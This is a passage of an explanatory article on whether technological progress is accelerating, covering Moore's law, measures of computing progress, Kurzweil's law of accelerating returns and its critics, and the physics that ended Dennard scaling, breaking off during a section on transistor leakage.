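# Accelerating technological change and the slowdown in computing progress

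## What is growing: Moore's law and the other measures of computing progress

Accelerating change is the claim that technological progress gets faster over time. Its defenders point mainly to computing, and especially to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little added cost. A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that holds many of them and their wiring. For decades, more transistors meant more memory and more calculation for the same money, so people came to use Moore's law as shorthand for the progress of computers in general. That progress can be measured in several ways, and people disagree about whether computing has slowed partly because they measure different quantities.

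### Moore's two forecasts

Gordon Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an American chip maker, when he published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), a four-page magazine article. Moore argued that, at any given time, a certain number of components per chip makes each component cheapest. Adding components to a simple chip barely changes the cost of making it, so the average cost per component falls. But a more complex chip is more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it, and past some point the losses from ruined chips exceed the savings from adding components. Moore estimated that the cheapest number was 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much. The number had been doubling roughly every year, and at that pace it would reach 65,000 in 1975.

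Moore had little evidence for his forecast. He drew his line through five points covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, and he called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" than the short-term one. The forecast nevertheless did well. Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, which he had co-founded, analyzed the sources of the growth. His *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) compared the first planar transistor of 1959 with the most complex chip of 1975. Sixteen yearly doublings amount to growth of about 65,000-fold. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely, which together explain a factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", by which he meant that designers had learned to use more of the silicon for components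 and less for insulation and wiring.

The third source, cleverness, had nearly run out because chips had little unused area left. Moore estimated that it could contribute one more factor of four, and forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. His figures support this forecast. Of the sixteen doublings, larger chips had supplied about 4.3, finer lines 5 and cleverness 6.6. Larger chips and finer lines alone would have given 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years.

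The new pace set in sooner than Moore expected. In *Establishing Moore's Law*, Ethan Mollick (2006) attributes this to the failure of a type of memory chip that Moore had counted on, which was disturbed by natural background radiation. Moore therefore predicted the growth rate correctly but overestimated the number of components per chip.

A third version, that chip performance doubles every eighteen months, comes from David House, a colleague of Moore's at Intel. House reasoned that later chips would have more transistors and also faster ones.

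### Why it is not a law of physics

Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) describes the law as an observation of a long-term trend, and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) treats it as a statement about the best rate at which chip makers can draw economic value from better manufacturing. No law of physics sets the two-year period, so the trend continues only as long as engineers can find a way to make the next generation of chips and somebody is willing to pay for it.

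Mollick argues that Moore's law was never a single law. The 1965 version concerned the number of components per chip at which each component cost least, when chips still competed with separate parts wired together by hand. By 1975 that competition was over, and Moore attributed the trend to technology. In the early 1980s people read the law as a rule about memory chips, which were then the densest chips on sale. In Mollick's view, each revision fitted the law to the changing industry, which made a series of different predictions look like a single accurate one.

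He also describes a feedback loop in which firms took the predicted doubling as a production goal and confirmed the prediction by meeting it. That helps to explain why the line is so smooth. It can't be the whole explanation, since the industry also wanted yearly doublings to continue after the mid-1970s, and they didn't. But because the record partly reflects firms working toward a goal, half a century of doublings is good evidence of what a rich industry achieved while it could still shrink its product and find buyers for it, and weaker evidence about a period in which either condition fails.

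### Seven measures of computing progress

| Measure | Definition | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Number of transistors on one chip | A count |
| Transistor density | Transistors per unit of chip area | Millions per square millimetre |
| Cost per transistor | Cost of a processed wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it | Dollars |
| Clock speed | Cycles per second at which a processor steps through its work | Gigahertz (billions per second) |
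| Energy per operation | Electrical energy that one calculation consumes | Joules |
| Price-performance | Computation obtained per unit of money | Operations per second per dollar |
| Total computing power in use | Combined capacity of all the chips in operation | Operations per second |

Transistor count and transistor density differ by the size of the chip. A manufacturer can raise the count by making the chip larger, as Moore's factor of 20 illustrates, without changing the density. Even careful writers confuse the two. Our World in Data, for example, defines transistor density as "the number of transistors on integrated circuits". The name of a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology such as "3 nm", is not a reliable guide to density either. The smallest feature in a 130-nanometre chip did measure 130 nanometres, as the Stanford Emerging Technology Review explains, but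 marketers kept lowering the number after it stopped corresponding to any physical length.

Cost per transistor depends partly on the cost of a processed wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once. If a new process doubles the density of transistors and a processed wafer costs the same as before, the cost per transistor halves. If the wafer costs twice as much, the cost per transistor doesn't change. Moore's 1965 article was about cost, and Intel's *Press Kit* still includes a "minimal rise in cost" in its definition of the law. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review dates the levelling-off of cost per transistor to around 2012. An engineer who defines Moore's law by cost can therefore say it ended around then, while one who counts only transistors can say it continued.

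Clock speed used to rise along with the transistor count because of Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors switch faster while power per unit of chip area stays constant. After about 2005, clock speed stalled at 3 to 4 gigahertz, and designers used the extra transistors to build processors that work in parallel. This greatly speeds up the arithmetic of AI models, which splits easily into many small multiplications, but does little for programs that must run their steps in order.

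Energy per operation determines how much computing a given power supply and cooling system can support. According to Our World in Data, it halved about every 1.5 years over six decades. This trend is called Koomey's law, after Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of information technology. It has begun to slow, according to *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026), a news summary of a magazine analysis.

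Price-performance depends partly on the seller's price, which engineers do not control. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) defines it as calculations per second for each inflation-adjusted dollar. GPUs, or graphics processing units, carry out many calculations at once and are the main hardware for training AI. The measure can rise even when a chip gets no faster. On an index kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100 line of GPUs rose from 0.80 at the start of 2023 to 1.00 at the end of 2025. Epoch used the same performance figure throughout, so the rise came from a fall in the estimated price, from $30,000 to $26,000, and from the adjustment for inflation. Epoch takes peak performance from the maker's specification sheet, so a buyer whose software or memory cannot keep up with the chip gets less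 than the index implies.

Total computing power in use also depends on how many chips people buy. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $120 billion spent on AI chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars, a 1.6-fold increase. The average dollar bought 1.9 times as much performance in 2025 as in 2024. Together, these increases mean that the computing power sold in a year slightly more than tripled, and higher spending accounts for a good part of that growth. The total in use also includes older chips that still run. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025 as well.

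### Doubling times and the shapes of growth

A doubling time is easier to picture than a percentage, but the effect of a small difference in doubling time is easy to underestimate. A quantity that doubles every $T$ years grows by a factor of $2^{t/T}$ in $t$ years. Over a decade, a quantity with a doubling time of two years grows by a factor of $2^5 = 32$, while one with a doubling time of three years grows by a factor of $2^{10/3}$, or about 10. The corresponding annual growth rates are 41 percent and 26 percent. The slower quantity is behind by a factor of about three after one decade and about ten after two.

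Forecasts of technology mostly assume one of three curves. In exponential growth the doubling time never changes:

$$N(t) = N_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

Here $N_0$ is the starting value. On a logarithmic axis, where equal steps upward multiply the value by the same number, this curve is a straight line. Moore drew his 1965 graph on such an axis.

In faster-than-exponential growth the doubling time itself shrinks. The simplest case is the hyperbola:

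$$N(t) = \frac{C}{t^* - t}$$

$C$ is a constant and $t^*$ is a fixed date. If that date is twenty years away, the first doubling takes ten years, the second five and the third two and a half. The formula gives infinity at $t^*$, so it must stop being accurate before then. Milder curves also have a shrinking doubling time, but their value stays finite at every date. All of these curves bend upward on a logarithmic axis.

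Logistic growth looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling, $K$:

$$N(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_m)}}$$

The date $t_m$ is when the quantity reaches half the ceiling, and $r$ is the early growth rate. The growth rate at any moment is $r(1 - N/K)$, so the early part of the curve shows little sign of the coming slowdown. If a quantity starts out doubling every two years, its current doubling time at a tenth of the ceiling is still only 2.2 years, a difference that scattered data can easily hide. At half the ceiling, it is four years.

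### Slowing and accelerating in the same decade

The word "accelerating" is ambiguous even when applied to a single quantity. If a chip has one billion transistors and its successors double that count every two years for a decade, then every three years for another, the count reaches 32 billion after the first decade and about 320 billion after the second. Progress slowed if measured by the growth rate, but it sped up more than ninefold if measured by the number of transistors added, which rose from 31 billion in the first decade to about 290 billion in the second. Both descriptions are correct. Most of the dispute about accelerating change concerns the growth rate, which is the stricter test. A plain exponential does not pass it because its growth rate is constant.

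The contrast is wider still between measures of different quantities. Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, presented counts of transistors on central processing units, the general-purpose processors of ordinary computers, and concluded that Moore's law "is definitely slowing". The data run to 2025 and come from a public database that Koomey (2026), in *MIT processor database just released*, describes as a joint project with MIT. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, however, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Koomey's figures are for single processors, while Epoch's are for all the AI chips sold worldwide. The worldwide total can grow quickly even as transistor counts per processor grow more slowly, at least while buyers can fund their purchases and the chips keep improving in other ways.

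There are three broad views on which of these quantities matters for the future. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil holds that each generation of technology helps to build the next, so capability keeps growing at least exponentially even when one kind of hardware reaches its limits. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. Others hold that shrinking transistors drove most of the growth, that physics and the cost of factories are now ending the shrinking, and that nothing in sight can replace it at the same pace. On the third view, growth continues from other sources, including specialized chips, better algorithms and larger investment. Koomey, who documented the slowdown, still expects gains from the layers of computing above the transistor if firms change their technology, organization and business models to capture them.

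## The view that accelerating change is a law

Nobody expects transistors to shrink forever, so the case for accelerating change cannot depend on their shrinking. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that computing had improved exponentially since before the transistor, and that Moore's law described only the latest technology to continue the trend. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 but thought computing would keep growing exponentially.

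### Kurzweil's premises

The argument starts from a feedback loop: engineers use the tools from one generation of a technology to build the next, so better tools bring the next improvement sooner. Kurzweil (2004) points out in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* that people designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004, designers were using workstations that worked out many of the details.

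In a second feedback loop, people put more resources into improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective. Kurzweil thinks this makes the growth rate itself increase, so the doubling time shrinks.

Kurzweil concedes that any single method of computing, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve (a logistic curve) and levels off as it nears its limit. He says Moore's law is one of these S-curves and will flatten like the others. He claims exponential growth only for the whole series of paradigms, in which a new one takes over each time an old one fails.

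Kurzweil argues that a new paradigm arrives in time because a maturing one creates pressure for its own replacement. Research money moves to the alternatives, and by the time the old method stalls, the next one is usually working in some niche. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes, the glass valves that did the switching in early computers, until they could no longer make them smaller and still hold the vacuum. By around 1960, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios.

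The timing matters more than Kurzweil's account suggests. Suppose that each paradigm lasts twenty years and raises performance a thousandfold, or about ten doublings. Performance then doubles every two years on average. If one successor arrives ten years late, the same gain takes thirty years, and the doubling time over that stretch is three years. A chain of S-curves therefore adds up to a steady exponential only if successors keep arriving on schedule and keep being big enough improvements. Kurzweil has four past successions in computing to support this premise, which are some evidence, but a small sample.

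He also addresses the standard objection that exponential growth exhausts its resources, as a population of rabbits does in a new habitat. He replies that technological evolution draws on two "relatively unbounded" resources: the ever better tools it has already produced, and the supply of new options from human ingenuity and changing markets. Matter and energy do set a final limit, but he doesn't expect computing to approach it this century. His reply is more convincing for ideas than for factories, which somebody has to pay for.

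Kurzweil means the law to cover much more than computing. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, in which the first cells took billions of years, the major body plans tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Stone tools and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, and the World Wide Web took a few. He estimates that the rate of progress now doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. (One gets that number by counting each decade at the pace it ends with. Continuous doubling gives about 15,000.)

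A figure like this is hard to interpret because progress has no unit. The apparent pace depends on who chooses the milestones, and people remember recent ones in more detail. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, a discussion of his 2005 book on the forum LessWrong, includes the complaint that he chose his examples selectively and left out technologies that did not follow his law. The argument can be checked in computing because calculations and dollars can both be counted.

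### From feedback to an equation

Kurzweil's essay includes a simple mathematical model, and *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, sets it out more carefully. $V$ is the power of computing, in calculations per second per unit of cost. $W$ is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge:

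$$V = c_1 W$$

Knowledge, in turn, accumulates at a speed proportional to computing power, because people use computers to work out how to build better ones:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V$$

Putting the first equation into the second gives

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c_1 c_2 W, \qquad W = W_0\, e^{c_1 c_2 t}$$

$W_0$ is the initial level of knowledge. Because knowledge grows in proportion to its own size, it grows exponentially, and computing power grows with it. The doubling time is constant at $\ln 2 / (c_1 c_2)$.

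To get faster growth, Kurzweil adds the money that people spend on computation, $N$, and assumes that it grows exponentially on its own account: $N = c_3 e^{c_4 t}$. New knowledge now depends on how many computers are at work as well as on the power of each:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 N V = c_1 c_2 c_3\, e^{c_4 t}\, W$$

The growth rate of knowledge is now $c_1 c_2 N$, so it rises in step with spending. If spending doubles every ten years, the doubling time of computing power halves every ten years. The solution is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially:

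$$W = W_0 \exp\!\left[\frac{c_1 c_2 c_3}{c_4}\left(e^{c_4 t} - 1\right)\right]$$

The final formula in the 2001 essay is mistaken. It reduces to a constant raised to the power $t^2$, so the growth rate rises by the same amount each year, whereas in a double exponential it rises by the same percentage each year. The 2005 appendix uses the correct form.

The assumption that matters is proportionality. A more general version of the model lets knowledge grow as some power of itself:

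$$\frac{dW}{dt} = k W^a$$

With $a = 1$ this is Kurzweil's exponential. With any $a$ above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil considers this case in the appendix but rejects it, because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. His growth rates therefore stay finite, so his "Singularity", the moment when change becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow, is not a mathematical singularity. He prefers a small addition to the linear case, because he argues that the value of a network of $n$ users rises roughly as $n \log n$. This again produces a double exponential.

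He gives no such treatment to values of $a$ below 1, where each discovery makes the next one harder. With $a = \tfrac{1}{2}$, knowledge eventually grows only as the square of time, and the doubling time keeps getting longer. Kurzweil calls the linear assumption conservative because independent innovations multiply one another. For example, a better circuit and a better processor design each speed up the machine by their own factor. Existing innovations do combine this way, but exponential growth also depends on how much work the next one takes, so feedback can exist and still be too weak to sustain it.

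### The price-performance chart

The evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each machine, Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 in constant dollars would buy. The series starts with the electromechanical equipment of the 1890 United States census and continues through relay machines of the Second World War, a vacuum-tube computer used to predict Eisenhower's election, and the transistor-based machines of the first space launches. It ends with personal computers built on integrated circuits, the fifth paradigm and the only one to which Moore's law applies.

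On the chart's logarithmic axis, Kurzweil's line bends upward instead of running straight. He reports that the speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He fits this formula to the data, where $S$ is calculations per second for $1,000 and $y$ is the year:

$$\log_{10} S = 6.00 \left(\frac{20.40}{6.00}\right)^{(y-1900)/100} - 11.00$$

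The formula implies a doubling time of about 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. By 2025 it should be under eleven months.

Kurzweil's explanation for this curve can be tested against the curve itself. On the formula, the growth rate rose 3.4-fold over the century. In his model the growth rate is proportional to spending, so spending should also have risen 3.4-fold. The 2005 appendix puts the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year. Dividing by 3.4 gives roughly $300 billion a year in 1900, which is far too much for an industry that then consisted of census tabulators and desk calculators. Actual spending must have risen many times more than 3.4-fold, so each extra dollar bought much less acceleration than the model implies. The equations therefore don't explain the rate, though the chart may be right and the feedback may be real.

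Kurzweil was still using the chart in 2025, the year after he published *The Singularity Is Nearer*. In a technology podcast interview, TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), he started it with a 1939 machine by the German engineer Konrad Zuse that did 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar, or about one every forty hours. He ended it with a recent Nvidia chip that does half a trillion per second per dollar. He called this a 75-quadrillion-fold improvement at constant cost and said better software had multiplied it further, by up to a million for some tasks. That October he told an audience at MIT that people "do not appreciate that the rate of progress is accelerating", according to MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025).

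Kurzweil's hardware figures are extraordinary, but they show less acceleration than he claims. A 75-quadrillion-fold improvement is 56 doublings, or one every year and a half over some 85 years. That average is slower than the one-year doubling he reported in 2001, as it should be if the early decades were slow. The comparison with the formula is more telling. For 2025 it gives about 50 trillion calculations per second per dollar. The Nvidia chip Kurzweil cites delivers about a hundredth of that, which is the formula's value for about 2019. A difference in the base year of the dollars might account for a factor of two. Starting from the formula's value for 2000, price-performance has doubled about every 1.4 years, while the formula predicts that the doubling time should have fallen from 1.2 years to 0.9. So on Kurzweil's numbers the exponential growth has continued, but the second level of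 growth, the shrinking of the doubling time, seems to have stopped.

### Did computing ever double steadily?

A different objection is that the steady trend never existed. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Ilkka Tuomi argued in 2002 that Moore's law could not be about to end because it "never was valid". He found that the transistor counts of Intel's processors had doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, about every 33 months after the 80386 appeared in the mid-1980s, and roughly every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. The counts then rose sharply, but much of the increase came from moving memory, which packs transistors more tightly, onto the processor chip. One version of Intel's Celeron had 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a couple of months later had 19 million, mostly because of the added memory.

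Tuomi also showed how much freedom the person drawing the chart has in dating the points. A 16-kilobit memory chip can be placed in 1976, when it became available, or in about 1983, when manufacturers shipped the most. With seven years of leeway, it isn't very hard to make the points fall on a line. The same is true of a chart of famous computers.

Kurzweil replied in 2003 and stood by exponential growth. He had already argued in the 2001 essay, and argued again in 2004, that transistor counts are one ingredient of one paradigm and that the right measure is computation per unit of cost, which also reflects better processor design. He expects a cascade of S-curves, so uneven growth is compatible with his view. Burg and Ausubel, in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, later found a similar pattern within a single paradigm, with the density of Intel's chips rising in six waves.

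Tuomi was clearly right to reject the popular version of Moore's law, in which transistor counts double every eighteen months. Starting from Intel's first processor in 1971, that rate would have given the Pentium 4 of 2000 about 1.4 billion more transistors than it had. The actual pace was very uneven, but the long-run average was close to Moore's 1975 forecast. The count rose from 2,250 in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, which is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or one about every two years, as Moore had said.

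Tuomi's survey of computer prices, unlike transistor counts, bears on Kurzweil's own claim. Economists adjust these prices for quality, so a price falls if the same money buys a better machine. Most studies available around 1990 had found declines of 20 to 30 percent a year. Tuomi converts this into a halving every 32 to 45 months, but he seems to have treated the declines as rates of increase. A price that falls by 20 percent a year halves in 37 months, and one that falls by 30 percent halves in 23. Both are still slower than a halving every eighteen months, so his conclusion stands, though by a smaller margin.

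The later figures are mixed. In one set of estimates that Tuomi reports, desktop computer prices fell by 18 percent a year up to 1989, 34 percent a year over the next five years and 41 percent a year from 1994 to 1999. The time it took prices to halve fell from 42 months to 16. This is the kind of acceleration Kurzweil describes, though not quite as fast as his one-year doubling. But another economist put the decline in the late 1990s at only 17 percent a year, and the decline in memory chip prices slowed from 41 percent a year in the late 1970s to 19 percent in the early 1990s.

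In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six data series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. Using only the record-setting machines, they tested whether each series was compatible with a constant doubling time. In all six, the doubling time had shrunk by a statistically significant amount.

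This is good evidence for Kurzweil against Tuomi's stronger statements, and it comes from people with no stake in the law. But Nagy and colleagues could not tell which accelerating curve was right. A hyperbola, a double exponential and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a break all fitted about equally well, with the double exponential a close third. A break would be awkward for Kurzweil, because it would mean that growth sped up once, perhaps around the Second World War when electronic computers arrived, and then settled at a new constant rate. The data also come from a collection published in 2006, so the test could not have detected any slowdown that began after that. I would not read a law into the result, but it does establish that computing grew faster than exponentially over the twentieth century as a whole.

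### Other holders, and a smaller claim

People who believe in accelerating change hold different versions of the idea. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, charted a century of computing per dollar in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, well before Kurzweil's essay, and used the chart to estimate when machines would match the brain. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, holds a more cautious version. Nagy and colleagues cite him for the view that the long-run trend is an exponential with an unchanging slope, which persists as one magnetic storage technology replaces another.

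The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge relied on a different mechanism. In a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, he predicted runaway progress once there were "entities with greater than human intelligence", which could then improve on themselves. His argument requires computing to keep improving only until such entities exist. *Accelerating Change 2004* (2004), a conference website, argues that acceleration has no early limit because accelerating systems do more with fewer resources as they go, and so escape the shortages that stop ordinary exponential growth.

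The way chips are built can also explain why computing grew exponentially, without any general law of evolution. A chip consists of a huge number of nearly identical parts, and its output is simple steps of calculation, so more parts mean more output. Reducing the length and width of each part by 30 percent halves its area and doubles the number that fit. A car designer cannot double fuel efficiency six times by making the parts smaller.

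Faster chips are of little use unless memory, communication and cooling keep up, because otherwise they sit idle. The work must also suit the machine. If a tenth of a program has to run step by step, parallel processors can make it at most ten times faster, however many there are. Designers got round this limit largely by giving the processors more data to work on at once.

Exponential progress also depends on buyers. Early in a product's life, each user shows it to others, so the number of users grows at a rate proportional to its size, as knowledge does in Kurzweil's first equation. Growth flattens as the market fills up. Firms keep sales growing exponentially by moving to a new product or technology before the old one saturates, and the growing sales pay for the next generation of chip factories.

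This account predicts exponential growth for as long as chips, whole systems and markets all keep expanding together. It gives reasons to expect such growth in computing but few to expect it elsewhere. It is also easier to prove wrong than Kurzweil's, because it specifies what has to keep working. The loop can also run backwards. If chips improve more slowly, customers have less reason to replace the ones they own, and manufacturers have less money for the next improvement.

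### What would count against the law

A law can survive the failure of four paradigms because it is strong, or because its defenders change what it measures whenever a trend ends. *It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017), a publication from Sandia National Laboratories, describes Moore's law as a "fluid idea" that cannot end because its definition changes with the industry. That may be a fair description of how engineers use the phrase, but a law defined that way cannot be used to forecast anything.

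Critics make the same charge against Kurzweil. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* accuses him of answering every technical obstacle by appealing to acceleration, and USC's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) interprets him as claiming that the law makes the Singularity inevitable. Successes shouldn't count as evidence for the law if no obstacle could ever count against it.

The charge is partly unfair. Kurzweil chose price-performance as his measure in 2001, before progress in transistors slowed, and said in the same essay that Moore's law would end. He also made dated forecasts, and by his own count 86 percent of those for 2009 came true.

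He has loosened the measure in other ways, however. In the 2001 essay, the figures from 2000 onward refer to a cheaper kind of calculation, the sort a simulated neural network needs, which Kurzweil reckoned would cost at most a hundredth as much as an ordinary one. That change of unit adds more than six doublings without any improvement in the hardware. In 2025 he added software gains. Both changes are defensible for estimating what computers can do, since AI does run on cheap, low-precision arithmetic and better software does help. They are less defensible for testing whether hardware is still keeping to its old trend, because software gains or a change of unit can hide a slowdown in hardware.

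A fair test would commit in advance to measuring calculations per second per constant dollar, for one kind of arithmetic at one level of precision. The strong form of the law, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, would fail if the doubling time lengthened over a couple of decades. The weak form, in which growth is merely exponential, would fail if the doubling time stayed above three years for a decade or more and no successor was already cheaper in some niche. Three years is a reasonable threshold because Kurzweil reports that doubling time for 1910 to 1950, the slowest stretch on his chart. The difference would be easy to see, since doubling every three years multiplies price-performance by about ten in a decade, while doubling every year multiplies it by about a thousand. A defender could not wait indefinitely for a new paradigm, since Kurzweil himself says that the next one is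 generally at work in a niche before the old one reaches its limit.

Kurzweil's own figures allow a rough version of the test. At half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, a $30,000 chip would perform 15 quadrillion per second, and in 2025 AI chips reached such speeds only in their least precise arithmetic. The 1.4-year doubling time since 2000 therefore includes the switch to less precise calculations. Without Kurzweil's factor of 100 for that switch, the improvement is 2,000-fold in 25 years, or one doubling every 2.3 years. The adjustment is crude, but the result is nearly twice the doubling time that his formula gives for 2000. This is evidence against the strong form but not against the weak form.

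## Physical limits on shrinking transistors

By Kurzweil's own figures, price-performance stopped accelerating sometime after 2000. Dennard scaling broke down around the same time, in the mid-2000s, and heat has constrained chip design ever since.

### How a transistor switches

In a processor's transistors, current flows between two terminals, the source and the drain, through a short strip of silicon called the channel. A thin layer of insulator separates the channel from a third terminal, the gate. With no voltage on the gate, the channel has hardly any free electrons and the transistor is off. A voltage on the gate creates an electric field that draws electrons into the channel. Once that voltage passes a level called the threshold voltage, current flows easily and the transistor is on.

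The gate stores charge, so the circuit has to supply that charge to turn the transistor on and drain it away to turn it off. Each on-off cycle turns an energy of $CV^2$ into heat, where $V$ is the supply voltage and $C$ is the capacitance, the charge stored per volt. At $f$ cycles per second, the power is

$$P = f\,C\,V^2$$

An ideal transistor would use power only while it switches, as The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) explains. Real transistors also leak a little current when off.

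### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when every length in a transistor, and its voltage, shrink by the same factor $\alpha$. Take $\alpha = 1.4$. The area of the transistor halves, so twice as many fit on a chip. The gate's capacitance is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator, so it falls by a factor of 1.4. The current also falls by 1.4, but the charge that the gate needs, $CV$, falls by a factor of 2, so the transistor switches 1.4 times faster. Its power becomes

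$$P' = (\alpha f)\cdot\frac{C}{\alpha}\cdot\left(\frac{V}{\alpha}\right)^2 = \frac{P}{\alpha^2}$$

Each transistor uses half the power and takes up half the area, so power per unit of area does not change. A chip of the same size does 2.8 times as much switching per second and gets no hotter.

Chip makers followed these rules only loosely, as Horowitz, Alon and colleagues showed in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005). Manufacturers kept the supply at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. They had just moved to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws current mainly while it switches, and the power this saved let them delay lowering the voltage. After that, voltage fell roughly in step with feature size, to about 1.3 volts at 130 nanometres. Power per unit of area still rose 30-fold, mainly because designers doubled the clock speed each generation instead of raising it 1.4-fold,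 so processors were already hot when the rules failed.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

Dennard scaling requires the threshold voltage to fall along with the supply voltage, and the random thermal motion of electrons prevents that. Even when a transistor is off, a few electrons have enough energy to get across the channel, and their number depends exponentially on the height of the barrier. The natural unit is the thermal voltage $kT/q$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $T$ the temperature and $q$ the charge of an electron. It is about 26 millivolts at room temperature, however small the transistor. To change the leakage current tenfold, the gate voltage has to change by at least

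$$\frac{kT}{q}\ln 10 \approx 60 \text{ millivolts}$$

If a transistor has a threshold of 300 millivolts, one Dennard step lowers it to 214 and raises the leakage about 27-fold. A second step lowers the threshold to 153 and brings the total increase in leakage to about 280-fold, on a chip that now holds four times as many transistors.

Designers can lower the supply voltage without lowering the threshold, but the transistor then switches more slowly. Horowitz and colleagues show that the best compromise is to let leakage power reach about 30 percent of switching power, which means that much of the leakage in fast chips of that period was deliberate. Past that point, a lower threshold uses more energy than it saves. As a result, the supply voltage has fallen only from about 1.3 volts at 130 nanometres to about 0.7 volts two decades later.

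Engineers had anticipated these problems. Dennard's 1974 paper already mentions leakage, according to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, and in 1995 Dennard and two colleagues expected it to stay manageable until 2004, which was an excellent forecast. It was much less certain whether anyone would find a way around the problem, and such workarounds have determined how fast chips have improved since.

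With the voltage fixed, the same calculation gives a different answer. Each generation still has $\alpha^2$ times as many transistors, each switching $\alpha$ times faster with a capacitance $\alpha$ times smaller, so the power of the whole chip grows by

$$\alpha^2 \cdot \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{\alpha} = \alpha^2 \approx 2$$

It doubles every generation. If designers also stop raising the clock speed, it still grows 1.4-fold.

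### More cores and dark silicon

Taylor (2012), in *Is Dark Silicon Useful?*, recalls that as late as 2002, researchers at a leading conference were recommending that processors split each instruction into as many as 50 or 60 small steps so that their clocks could run faster. Intel's Pentium 4 went from 20 steps to 31. But by 2004, a desktop computer could not remove more than about 100 watts of heat without expensive cooling, and Intel cancelled the next design.

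The power limit also applied to the parallel processors, or cores, that manufacturers turned to once clock speeds stalled. Taylor's example is a chip with four cores at 1.8 gigahertz, made on a 65-nanometre process. At 32 nanometres, two generations later, sixteen cores fit in the same area. But each transistor still uses half as much energy per switch, so the same power supports only twice as much switching. The designer can have four cores at 3.6 gigahertz, eight at 1.8 or sixteen at 0.9. The industry mostly chose eight, so the number of cores grew 1.4-fold per generation, although there was room for it to double.

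Dark silicon is the part of a chip that has to stay off or run slowly. Course slides from the University of Washington report a test in which researchers filled a chip with copies of a small circuit and limited its power to 3 watts. At 90 nanometres, 5 percent of the chip could run at full speed, but at 45 nanometres only 1.8 percent could. In *Dark silicon and the end of multicore scaling* (2011), Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues forecast that more than half of a chip would have to be off at 8 nanometres. They expected parallel programs to run 7.9 times faster by 2024, compared with 32 times if performance had doubled with each of the five chip generations.

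Designers can still use dark silicon by filling it with circuits that each do one job efficiently and stay off the rest of the time. Taylor's group built such circuits for common phone software and cut the energy per instruction from 91 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to 8. Buyers have also accepted much hotter chips, so spending more can ease the heat limit, at least for a while. Nvidia's latest data-centre GPUs consume 1.4 kilowatts, according to Live Science's *How small can a transistor get?*, and the next model may need nearly a kilowatt more.

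The decline in the energy that a transistor uses to switch has slowed. The Shape of Code fits two exponentials to this energy, an earlier one that halves every 1.3 years and a later one that halves every 3.2 years. Koomey's law, which describes whole computers, slowed less sharply. Energy per operation halved every 1.5 years before 2000 and every 2.7 years afterward, according to figures collected in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023).

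### Thin barriers and reshaped transistors

Besides thermal leakage, transistors also leak current through quantum tunnelling, in which an electron passes through a thin barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. Tunnelling became a serious problem once the insulator under the gate was less than about seven atoms thick. In 2007 manufacturers replaced the insulator with hafnium-based materials, which let the gate control the channel through a thicker layer.

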